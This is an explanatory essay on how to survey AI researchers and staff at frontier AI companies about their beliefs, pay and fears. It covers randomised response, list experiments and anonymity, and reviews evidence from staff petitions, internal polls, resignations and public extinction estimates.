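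Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement, then guessed what share of the target group would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. To get an average guess, Michael and colleagues treated each range as its midpoint, so "40–60%" counted as 50%.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 74% | Under 59% |
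| Most research published in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A language model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

The largest error was about scaling, but the average guess of 47% could mean that respondents didn't know what their colleagues thought, rather than that they wrongly believed scaling was popular. People who have no idea tend to choose the middle range, or to guess too high about as often as too low, and either produces an average near 50%. Another answer is better evidence of a real mistake. Half the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, so ignorance alone would have produced an average guess close to the right answer. The actual average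 was at least 12 points lower.

More confident people did not guess more accurately. Those who felt "completely confident" had the largest average error, though there were only about 16 of them.

Non-response could also make guesses look less accurate than they were. Respondents guessed the opinions of the whole target group, but Michael and colleagues could compare the guesses only with the opinions of the 5% who answered. Nearly three quarters of these respondents worked in academia. Of the academics, 82% thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of those in industry. If the two groups had been the same size, the overall share would have been 70%, a little closer to the average guess.

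Even so, the complaint about industry is probably widespread. More than half the company researchers shared it, and two years later a majority of UCL respondents agreed that the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities.

The finding that 67% thought most work in their field was dubious is harder to interpret. Some may have meant that the results were wrong, and others that they were unimportant. Large majorities also thought the field had been good for the world and would continue to be.

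### Do the 2019 answers still hold?

Several AI companies have loosened their limits on military work since Zhang and colleagues' survey. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which it had made after the Project Maven protest.

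*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) is the closest thing to a newer test. It surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024 and asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens. Most (74%) said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior. More than half had at some point regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

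Miklian and Hoelscher warn that their sample isn't random, and it consists of developers in general, few of whom may do AI research. The difference between their 74% and the 2019 results is therefore weak evidence that technology workers have become more obedient.

The 2019 answers about surveillance are a fairer comparison than those about weapons. Only about 29% of researchers said they would avoid working on surveillance for intelligence agencies, and a similar share said they would raise concerns with a superior. Allowing for overlap, at most about 38% would have taken at least one of the listed actions. That is higher than the later survey's 26%, but the later survey offered fewer ways to object, and the difference is small given how much the respondents and wording differed. The two surveys give little reason to think that attitudes to surveillance have changed much, and the later one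 had no questions about weapons.

The career risk of objecting may have changed more than attitudes have. In 2022, one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees argued that developers had a special duty to be stubborn about ethics because they could always find another job within a week or two. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (February 2026), Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, said that developers now worried about whether they could get another job at all, and that high pay also gave them a reason to keep quiet. Leading AI researchers are in a much stronger position, since companies compete to hire them.

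Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers to imagine that their employer had taken on military work. This has since happened to many researchers at AI companies. A new survey could ask whether their employer has begun such work since they joined, when they found out, and what they did about it.

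## How can a survey get candid answers about pay, employers and fears?

Someone at an AI company who receives a survey about military contracts, or about whether the company's products are dangerous, has good reasons to delete it or give a safe answer. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that people distort their answers only if they have someone in mind who might object, believe this person could find out or guess what they said, think this person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. For staff at AI companies, the person in mind is often the employer, and the consequences can be serious.

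### Why staff might hide what they think

In autumn 2026, some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain discovered that their contracts banned them for life from criticising the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company wouldn't enforce the ban against people who leave. Google has also dropped the lifelong part for new hires, but existing contracts still include it.

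British law overrides such clauses when a worker reveals something in the public interest, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. An opinion in a questionnaire probably doesn't qualify. People may stay silent even if they doubt that a court would uphold the clause. One employee said that if Google can't enforce it, the purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

Companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, so employees own them only if they stay long enough. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that, until 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose even vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief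 executive said the company had removed this provision from recent exit documents. Some foreign staff also depend on their employer for a visa.

*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected official complaints to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another insider was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures.

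These pressures can make people overstate their fears as well as understate them, so we can't assume that staff are always more worried than they admit. Most people want to look responsible, and at a company where everyone talks about safety, an engineer might exaggerate how worried she is and how much of her work is about safety. At another company, she might play down the same fears to seem level-headed.

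### Anonymous and confidential surveys

In a confidential survey, the organisers can connect answers to people but promise not to tell anyone who said what. In an anonymous survey, not even the organisers can make that connection. A team that emails everyone a personal link so that it can remind only those who haven't replied is running a confidential survey, even if the invitation calls it anonymous.

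*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) took some common precautions. It didn't collect IP addresses, which can reveal whose network someone is using, and it let respondents skip any question. But it also invited them to leave contact details for a prize draw. A team that does this has to store the details separately from the answers to keep the answers anonymous.

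The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six leading AI companies. The survey stores contact details separately, doesn't require respondents to name their employer, and asks them not to use a work device. AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. The monitoring may be harmless, but AI engineers are likely to notice the contradiction.

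Removing names and IP addresses doesn't make a survey anonymous if the remaining answers identify someone. Suppose a company has 2,500 employees, 30 of them work on the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and only one of those 30 is a director. If the director gives her employer, team and seniority, those three answers are enough to identify her.

Leaving a team's director out of the published tables may not protect her. If all 30 members of the team respond, and the report shows that 12 of them want the company to slow down and that 11 of the 29 below director level do, anyone can work out that the director does too. Results for even a large group reveal each member's answer if everyone in it answered the same way.

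The safest way to keep respondents from being identified is not to ask about teams at all. Organisers can also use two or three broad levels of seniority, publish no results for groups smaller than about ten, and keep individual responses private.

### Randomised response

Respondents still have to trust the organisers to follow these rules. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, requires less trust because chance determines some of the answers.

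Suppose a survey asks, "Have you ever kept quiet about a safety concern because you feared for your job?" Each respondent rolls a die that nobody else sees. Anyone who rolls one to four answers truthfully. Anyone who rolls a five answers "yes" and anyone who rolls a six answers "no", whatever the truth is. A "yes" may therefore only mean that the respondent rolled a five.

Two thirds of respondents answer truthfully and a sixth have to say yes, so:

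share saying yes = (2/3 × true share) + 1/6

If 30% say yes, the true share is (0.30 − 0.167) × 1.5 = 20%.

The forced answers make the result less precise. With 400 respondents, the formula given by Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, produces a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 percentage points

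If 400 people answered a direct question and 20% said "yes", the standard error would be √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 2.0 points. Randomised response would need nearly 1,200 people to be as precise. With only 400, it is still worth using if fear would bias the direct answer by more than about three points.

The die only partly hides a person's true answer. *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) discusses measures of how much an answer reveals about the person who gave it. In the example, 80 of the 400 people have kept quiet about a concern, and about 67 of them say yes, as do about 53 of the other 320. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that someone has kept quiet from 20% to 56%, and a "no" lowers it to 5%. An employer who saw the answers couldn't prove that anyone had kept quiet but might become suspicious. More forced answers would protect people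 better but make the estimate less precise.

Some people also break the rules. Someone who has never kept quiet about a concern may not want to say yes just because they rolled a five. If one respondent in ten says no whatever they roll, the share saying yes falls from 30% to 27%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 15.5%. Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden (2024), in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*, write that the technique removes only some evasive answers, and they compare statistical models for handling the rest. Randomised response still seems to work better than ordinary questions on average. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, combined 6 studies that checked individual answers against the truth with 32 that compared methods, and found that it gave more valid data.

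A survey of AI engineers should have respondents roll a real die at their own desks rather than use a spinner on the screen, because engineers know that a website can record where the spinner stops. Peeters and colleagues prefer the spinner, but they also note that people become more aware of threats to their privacy as they learn more about computers.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, people say only how many statements on a list are true of them, and not which ones. The organisers might show half the respondents these four:

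- I work from home at least one day a week.
- I have changed employer in the past three years.
- I cycle to work.
- I have spoken at a conference this year.

The other half, chosen at random, see the same four statements plus a fifth: "I think my employer releases models before they are safe." If the first group reports an average of 1.8 true statements and the second 2.0, the difference of 0.2 means that about 20% of respondents agree with the fifth.

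Anyone who says that all five statements are true reveals their opinion, a weakness that *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) describes. Organisers can make this rare by including some harmless statements that are true of few people.

The main problem with list experiments is imprecision, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people, a typical list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take 28,000 people. According to the paper's *Errata*, a list experiment with 2,000 people gets closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 3.9 points, or 5.6 points with 1,000 people. By the same calculation, the threshold for 400 people is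 about nine points.

Direct questions are rarely that far off. Blair and colleagues compared them with 264 list experiments and found that the bias was typically below ten percentage points. One of the largest biases was in surveys about authoritarian governments. In the 21 studies where researchers expected people to overstate their support, respondents overstated it by an average of 14 points. Employees of AI companies don't risk being imprisoned by their employer for criticism, but they also depend on powerful people who would rather hear praise.

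Wolter and Diekmann warn in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* that these techniques can count innocent people as guilty, so a higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose that one respondent in ten doesn't read the list and picks a number at random. These people would average 2 with four statements and 2.5 with five, so the survey would find that 5% of respondents agreed with the fifth statement even if nobody did.

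No published survey of AI workers seems to have used randomised response or a list experiment. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments to measure AI models' beliefs on sensitive subjects. In July 2026, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) used list experiments to ask paid participants in online studies whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete one. The researchers gave 1,996 people two lists each, with the sensitive statement on one of them, which roughly halves the variance of an ordinary list experiment. Another 504 people answered the question directly.

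In a survey as large as UCL's, the standard error would be about one percentage point for randomised response and three for a list experiment, so either would be practical. A survey of a few hundred staff at frontier AI companies should probably rely on real anonymity and direct questions, and use randomised response only for one or two subjects that could get someone fired.

### A questionnaire that links jobs to beliefs

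To find out whether people's jobs are related to what they believe, a survey has to ask the same people about both. The four main questions could come in this order:

| Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|
| What, if anything, worries you most about AI? | Respondent's own words |
| How did you divide your working time last month? | Percentages adding up to 100 |
| How likely is AI to cause a particular catastrophe by a particular date? | Probability |
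| How much were you paid last year, and what would your unvested shares be worth if you left tomorrow? | Bands |

The open-text question comes first because mentioning a danger puts it in people's minds. In the UCL survey, far more people ticked misinformation on a list than named it unprompted. The words "if anything" make it easy for respondents to say that nothing worries them. The organisers should publish categories of answers rather than the answers themselves, since colleagues might recognise someone's turn of phrase or a detail about a project.

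The question about time measures how people divide their work among categories, which could be making systems more capable, making them safer, applying them, and everything else, such as managing people. If people could choose only one label, an engineer who spends 90% of her time on safety and one who spends 40% might both choose "safety". Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, can make the model both safer and more useful. The question needs a category for such work, or people who want to look responsible may count all of it as safety. The question about time must also come before the one about catastrophe, because someone who has just given a high probability of catastrophe may be embarrassed to admit that they spend all their time making AI more powerful.

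The probability question should name one outcome and one date. A random half of the sample should get the question in a different format, since the format affects the answers.

A survey can ask about pay last, because that question is the most likely to make people quit the survey, and by then they have answered the others. Pay ranges are less intrusive than exact amounts, make people harder to identify, and are easier for staff who don't know what their shares in a private company are worth.

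The question about unvested shares matters more than the one about salary. Two researchers may each earn $500,000 a year, but one has no unvested shares and the other would lose $4 million worth by leaving. The second has a much stronger reason to stay, and perhaps to believe that the company is doing good.

It is better to ask AI staff how much stock they own, and let analysts look for a connection with their beliefs, than to ask whether the stock affects their opinions. Answers to the second question would be hard to trust. Blair and colleagues describe a survey after Kenya's 2007 election that asked whether politicians had given people money, and whether the money had influenced their vote. People admitted taking money about as often when asked directly as in a list experiment, but they were much less willing to admit directly that it had influenced them.

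People who won't tick a pay band might accept the method in *New randomized response technique for estimating the population total* (2021), which estimates amounts from yes-or-no answers. The organisers could show each respondent a random amount between zero and $2 million and ask only whether they earn more. If 25% say yes, average pay is about 25% of $2 million, or $500,000, provided nobody earns more than $2 million. The organisers could also compare average pay for worried and unworried staff this way, though much less precisely than with pay bands.

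The questionnaire could also ask how often in the past year respondents had kept a concern about their company to themselves. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) similarly asked students how often they had cheated, not whether they had, and put the question in the middle of the survey, after some easier ones. A "don't know" option, which Zhang and colleagues offered on almost every question in their 2019 survey, is also useful. If more people choose it in one version of a question than in another, that version may be making them uneasy.

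Detailed answers about employer, work, pay and shares can identify people in an anonymous survey. Six employers, four kinds of work, five pay bands and four bands for shares make 480 possible combinations. In a survey with 400 respondents, many people would be the only ones with their combination. Asking for the type of employer instead of its name would help most, because a company that obtained the data would find it harder to identify its own staff.

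### A conditional pledge to stop work

In May 2026, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, proposed a survey on a much riskier subject. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that many researchers continue work that worries them because they feel powerless to change anything alone. Under its proposal, each researcher would promise to stop improving AI models for some months, but only if enough people at every leading company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

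The plan was partly inspired by synthetic biologists who agreed to halt work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. A survey would first ask staff whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. If enough were willing, a secure website would then collect signatures and publish only the number from each company, with the company names disguised, until the target was reached. At that point it would release the signatories' names.

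The survey could also help set the target, by asking each person how many colleagues would have to sign before they would. Suppose that at one company 60 people would sign if the target were at least 50, and another 90 only if it were at least 200. A target of 50 would succeed with 60 signatures, but a target of 200 would fail because only 150 people would sign.

These answers would be stated intentions, which have been a poor guide to whether people resign. The pledge removes one reason not to act, the fear of doing so alone, but respondents could still change their minds when they had to give up their pay.

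The hardest problem is checking that people work where they say they do without alerting their employers. A message to a work email address passes through the employer's system, and the author sees no risk-free way to confirm such an address. To check where people work, AIWI's survey relies partly on how it recruits them and partly on questions that only insiders should be able to answer. But a former employee could answer many of those questions, and so could a manager who wanted to see what staff were being asked.

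A few impostors might shift a survey's percentages by only a point or two, but they could do much more damage to the pledge. If false signatures helped it reach its target, the website would publish the names of real employees even though fewer of their colleagues had signed than promised.

The author expects the survey to need approval from an ethics board, which would ask how the organisers would protect respondents. The organisers would therefore need to find a university or research institute as a partner, as AIWI did.

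Even a perfectly secret pledge exposes people to retaliation once it takes effect. Staff who stop work against their managers' wishes could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The pledge's provisional list of companies includes two in China, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff could also attract the government's attention. The pledge needs enough signatures at every company, so too few at either of these would stop it from taking effect. The author asks whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile.

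A commenter questioned whether a walkout would slow AI much if progress depends more on computing power than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that the researchers may have little time left to make a major impact.

Many staff at these companies are willing to take a public position. A copy of the signature list for a public statement by frontier company employees, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories in late July, 867 of them by name. But about a quarter of them chose to stay anonymous, even though signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up several months' work.

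## What do staff at the leading AI companies believe about their work?

Nobody seems to have published an independent survey that sampled staff at frontier AI companies from a known list. The Delphi study of AI risks included nine people from such companies, and the 2025 interviews on automating AI research included seven. The other evidence comes from a petition, one company's polls of its own staff, and employees who speak in public or to journalists.

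The main obstacle is the lack of a sampling frame, since only the companies have complete lists of their employees.

The closest thing to an independent survey is an anonymous questionnaire from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Coventry University. AIWI invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to take part. It asks whether they know how to raise a concern, what would stop them, and how their company evaluates the concerns it receives. It doesn't ask how dangerous they think AI is. The respondents are a convenience sample, and there is no meaningful response rate because nobody knows how many employees saw the invitation. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't seem to have released any results.

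METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affects their productivity. Few seem to have worked at frontier companies. METR (2026) reports that only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and that it also recruited its own staff and their contacts. It recommends repeating the survey inside the major AI companies.

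### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories warn of a "real risk" that AI progress will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical and regulatory means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

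The request is modest because it would create the means to slow AI down without committing anyone to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the day of publication has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

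| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories a day later and more than 1,300 in early September. The organisers had probably collected most of the names before publishing the statement.

The share of each company's staff who signed would be more useful, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for how many people Anthropic or OpenAI employed in July. Anthropic's share would be 18% if it had 3,000 employees and 9% if it had 6,000. Google's share is harder to estimate because the list doesn't consistently separate DeepMind from the rest of the company, which is many times larger. One Google signatory, for example, works on security for media companies that use its cloud service.

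The signatories include chief scientists, but also recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, so dividing the number of signatories by the number of researchers would exaggerate support among researchers.

### What a petition can show

A petition gives a rough minimum for how many people agree with a statement. If 533 people at Anthropic signed and meant it, at least that many there agreed. It doesn't give a maximum, because people can't use it to record disagreement. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, but they may also have missed the email, disliked petitions, feared publicity or thought the request too weak.

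We learn slightly more from a survey with a low response rate than from a petition, because the survey also counts some people who disagree. In the earlier example, 150 of 1,000 people answered and 60 were concerned. The other 90 weren't, so the true share couldn't be above 91%. If 60 of the 1,000 had signed a petition instead, the true share could be as high as 100%.

Even the minimum is only rough, because some people sign statements they don't quite believe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed this one, as did several of the company's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. A junior engineer at Anthropic who signed was publicly agreeing with the boss, which takes less courage than signing a protest and might even help their career. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of dissent inside the companies. They also don't show that Anthropic's staff are more worried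 than Google's, since the difference in signatures could come from the founders' support or from how the statement spread among colleagues.

Despite this support from the top, the 267 anonymous signatories may have worried about managers further down, or about strangers on the internet.

People also signed the same text for different reasons. In the comments on the statement's website, an OpenAI employee writes of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while a Google researcher compares AI to electricity and wants society to be deliberate about how it introduces the technology. Both support the request, but they would probably answer ESPAI's question about extinction very differently.

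### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

Anthropic seems to have published more about its employees' opinions than any other frontier company. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, its AI model, and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the results.

The organisers found 68 of the respondents by posting the survey in several Slack channels. They also picked 20 varied teams from the company's organisation chart and directly messaged five to ten people in each. Of the 207 people they messaged, 64 (31%) responded, which is about twice ESPAI's response rate in 2023. Comparing these 64 people with the 68 volunteers from Slack would give some idea of how much self-selection affected the results.

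On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and most people kept design decisions and strategy for themselves.

In interviews, some engineers said they were delighted that they could work outside their speciality. Others missed writing code, or feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. Many were unsure what their careers would look like in a few years, and one said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Several said junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude instead of to them, although about half of those interviewed had seen no change in how their team worked together.

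This is some of the best evidence about how AI researchers see their jobs, a subject that the large surveys mostly leave out. The answers weren't anonymous, however, so employees had a reason to exaggerate the benefits of Claude, their company's main product, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may have done so. The complaints about lost skills and lonelier work are easier to believe, because employees had less reason to invent them.

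The study was about daily work, so it can't show how many of the 132 feared a catastrophe.

### Sixteen people and a safety threshold

Some of Anthropic's staff polls have affected its safety decisions. Under the company's safety policy, a model that could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher would require stricter precautions, because such a model might greatly speed up the development of more dangerous ones. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were doing so well on its automated tests of this ability that the tests were no longer very informative. To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had the ability, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

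METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, examines the company's reasoning, including a survey of its staff. In the question METR considered most important, staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

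Five of the 16 initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

METR found several other problems:

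- **The options were too broad.** Someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as someone who thought there was none. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.
- **The wording was leading.** The introduction told staff that the survey was a main input to the decision about stricter precautions. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
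- **Anthropic followed up selectively.** It contacted people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could only push the result in one direction. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.
- **The sample was small.** Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had chosen the lowest option, as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed.

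METR concluded that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from this model was very low, but mainly because of METR's own tests and because the model had been in public use for months with no credible reports that it had automated a field of research.

Staff are well placed to judge whether a model can do their job, since they know the job and have used the model. But these employees knew they were helping to decide whether their employer would face extra restrictions. An outside organisation could have asked a larger random sample of staff the same question, without telling them which answer would trigger the restrictions.

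Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a survey of 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model. One of the 18 (about 6%) thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, but with so few people surveyed, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

Other companies have published less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares companies' safety policies and finds that only xAI's mentions surveying employees. xAI planned to ask them about future developments such as gains in AI's abilities, which also concerns progress rather than danger.

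### Can staff be twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees have reported rapidly growing benefits from AI:

| Date | AI model | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude models of the time | 1.5 times as high |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Best unreleased model | About 12 times |

The March figure is the median answer from 130 employees, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself thought the real number was somewhat lower. The last two come from METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR did use staff opinion, in the form of interviews and informal polls on Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

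But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was because people had answered with little effort and because a more productive employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR based its main estimate on benchmark scores, which had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025.

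Both figures could be right. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, such as writing code, and the other half goes on waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't speed up. Development then takes 54% as long as before, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, software developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. One reason may be that people count work they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, an engineer might say Claude saved them a day by building a chart in ten minutes, even though they would never have made the chart without it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, 27% of the work people did with Claude was of this kind. METR tried to account for this by asking 349 technical workers about both speed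 and value. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in that survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. If so, even informed insiders' estimates depend on what they recently read about the subject.

Outsiders can't check how much weight METR gave to its interviews with Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

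### Do "the people building AI" think it could kill everyone?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post on X that drew more than 100 million views, he wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over, the Los Angeles Times reports.

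Two people who lead safety teams at Anthropic publicly supported a colleague who had resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

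If Coxon's "could" means only that the chance isn't zero, his claim is probably true of most people who build AI, but it's also true of many who don't. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Researchers at frontier companies seem more likely than academics to take self-improving AI seriously, so their median may well be at least as high.

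Coxon's claim is much stronger because its deadline is about 2030. ESPAI's question had no time limit, and Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. "Pacing the Frontier", which Coxon and Hubinger had both signed, doesn't mention a date or deaths. No public evidence shows that most staff at these companies see a serious chance of extinction by 2030.

Coxon's post suggests opinions differ between companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt trapped in a race. If he was right about OpenAI, many of its staff don't share his fears, or don't feel them deeply.

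Journalists found many employees who agreed with him. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on interviews with a dozen people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One Anthropic employee had written in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Six interviewees said some workers were urging executives to pause development.

But "we all" in a group chat refers only to the people in that chat. Staff who think the fears are overblown have little reason to join a chat about them or to call a reporter. They may also keep quiet to avoid arguing in public with distressed colleagues.

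The non-profit Palisade Research admits that its series of video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic has the same weakness. It found interviewees through its own contacts, mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews when SMARTmania reported on the series, and only one of those 12 people had worked at Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

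### Personal estimates

The estimates that people at or near these companies have given in public look alike but refer to different things:

| Person | Position | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind researcher | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |
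| Geoffrey Hinton | Formerly at Google | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Up to 20% | AI destroying humanity |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

Averaging these numbers would make no sense because they refer to different outcomes and only Hubinger's has a date. They also come from people who chose to make their numbers public. Hubinger, Nanda and Irving have all worked on AI safety, and people often choose that work because they are already worried about AI.

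According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Many of ESPAI's respondents may have meant something similar when they wrote 5%. Hubinger's estimate is alarming even when read this way. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making AI systems safe if they are far more intelligent than people. His colleagues can confirm or dispute that more easily than a probability, because it is a statement about his own field.

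Some people suspect that AI companies encourage this kind of talk because it makes their products sound powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Coxon is unlikely to have had that motive, since he was leaving the company and attacking it, and he held no senior position there. Executives may be more likely to have it, but they also have a reason to avoid frightening investors and regulators.

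A survey could test Marks's claim about seniority. Founders and chief scientists are prominent among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", but the website lists the best-known names first, and nobody has counted what share of senior and junior staff signed. An outside team could ask each company for a random sample of, say, 500 employees across three broad levels of seniority. If 300 answered, the margin of error for the whole sample would be about six percentage points, although non-response could add further error.

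Such a survey would have been more informative before September. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to improve AI more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed. An employee who now says that AI is moving too fast is repeating the chief executive's public position. That could make employees who believe it more willing to say so, but it could also lead ambitious employees to say it without believing it.

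### What resignations show

Coxon's departure was one of several in 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it planned to put advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could lead to users being manipulated.

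Two founders of xAI also left that week. They posted friendly farewells, while Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew (2026) notes that turnover is normal at large technology companies, but sees a broader ethical problem behind so many prominent exits in a short time.

Counting these departures doesn't measure concern about catastrophe, because Hitzig's objection was about advertising and privacy, and the xAI founders may have had no objection.

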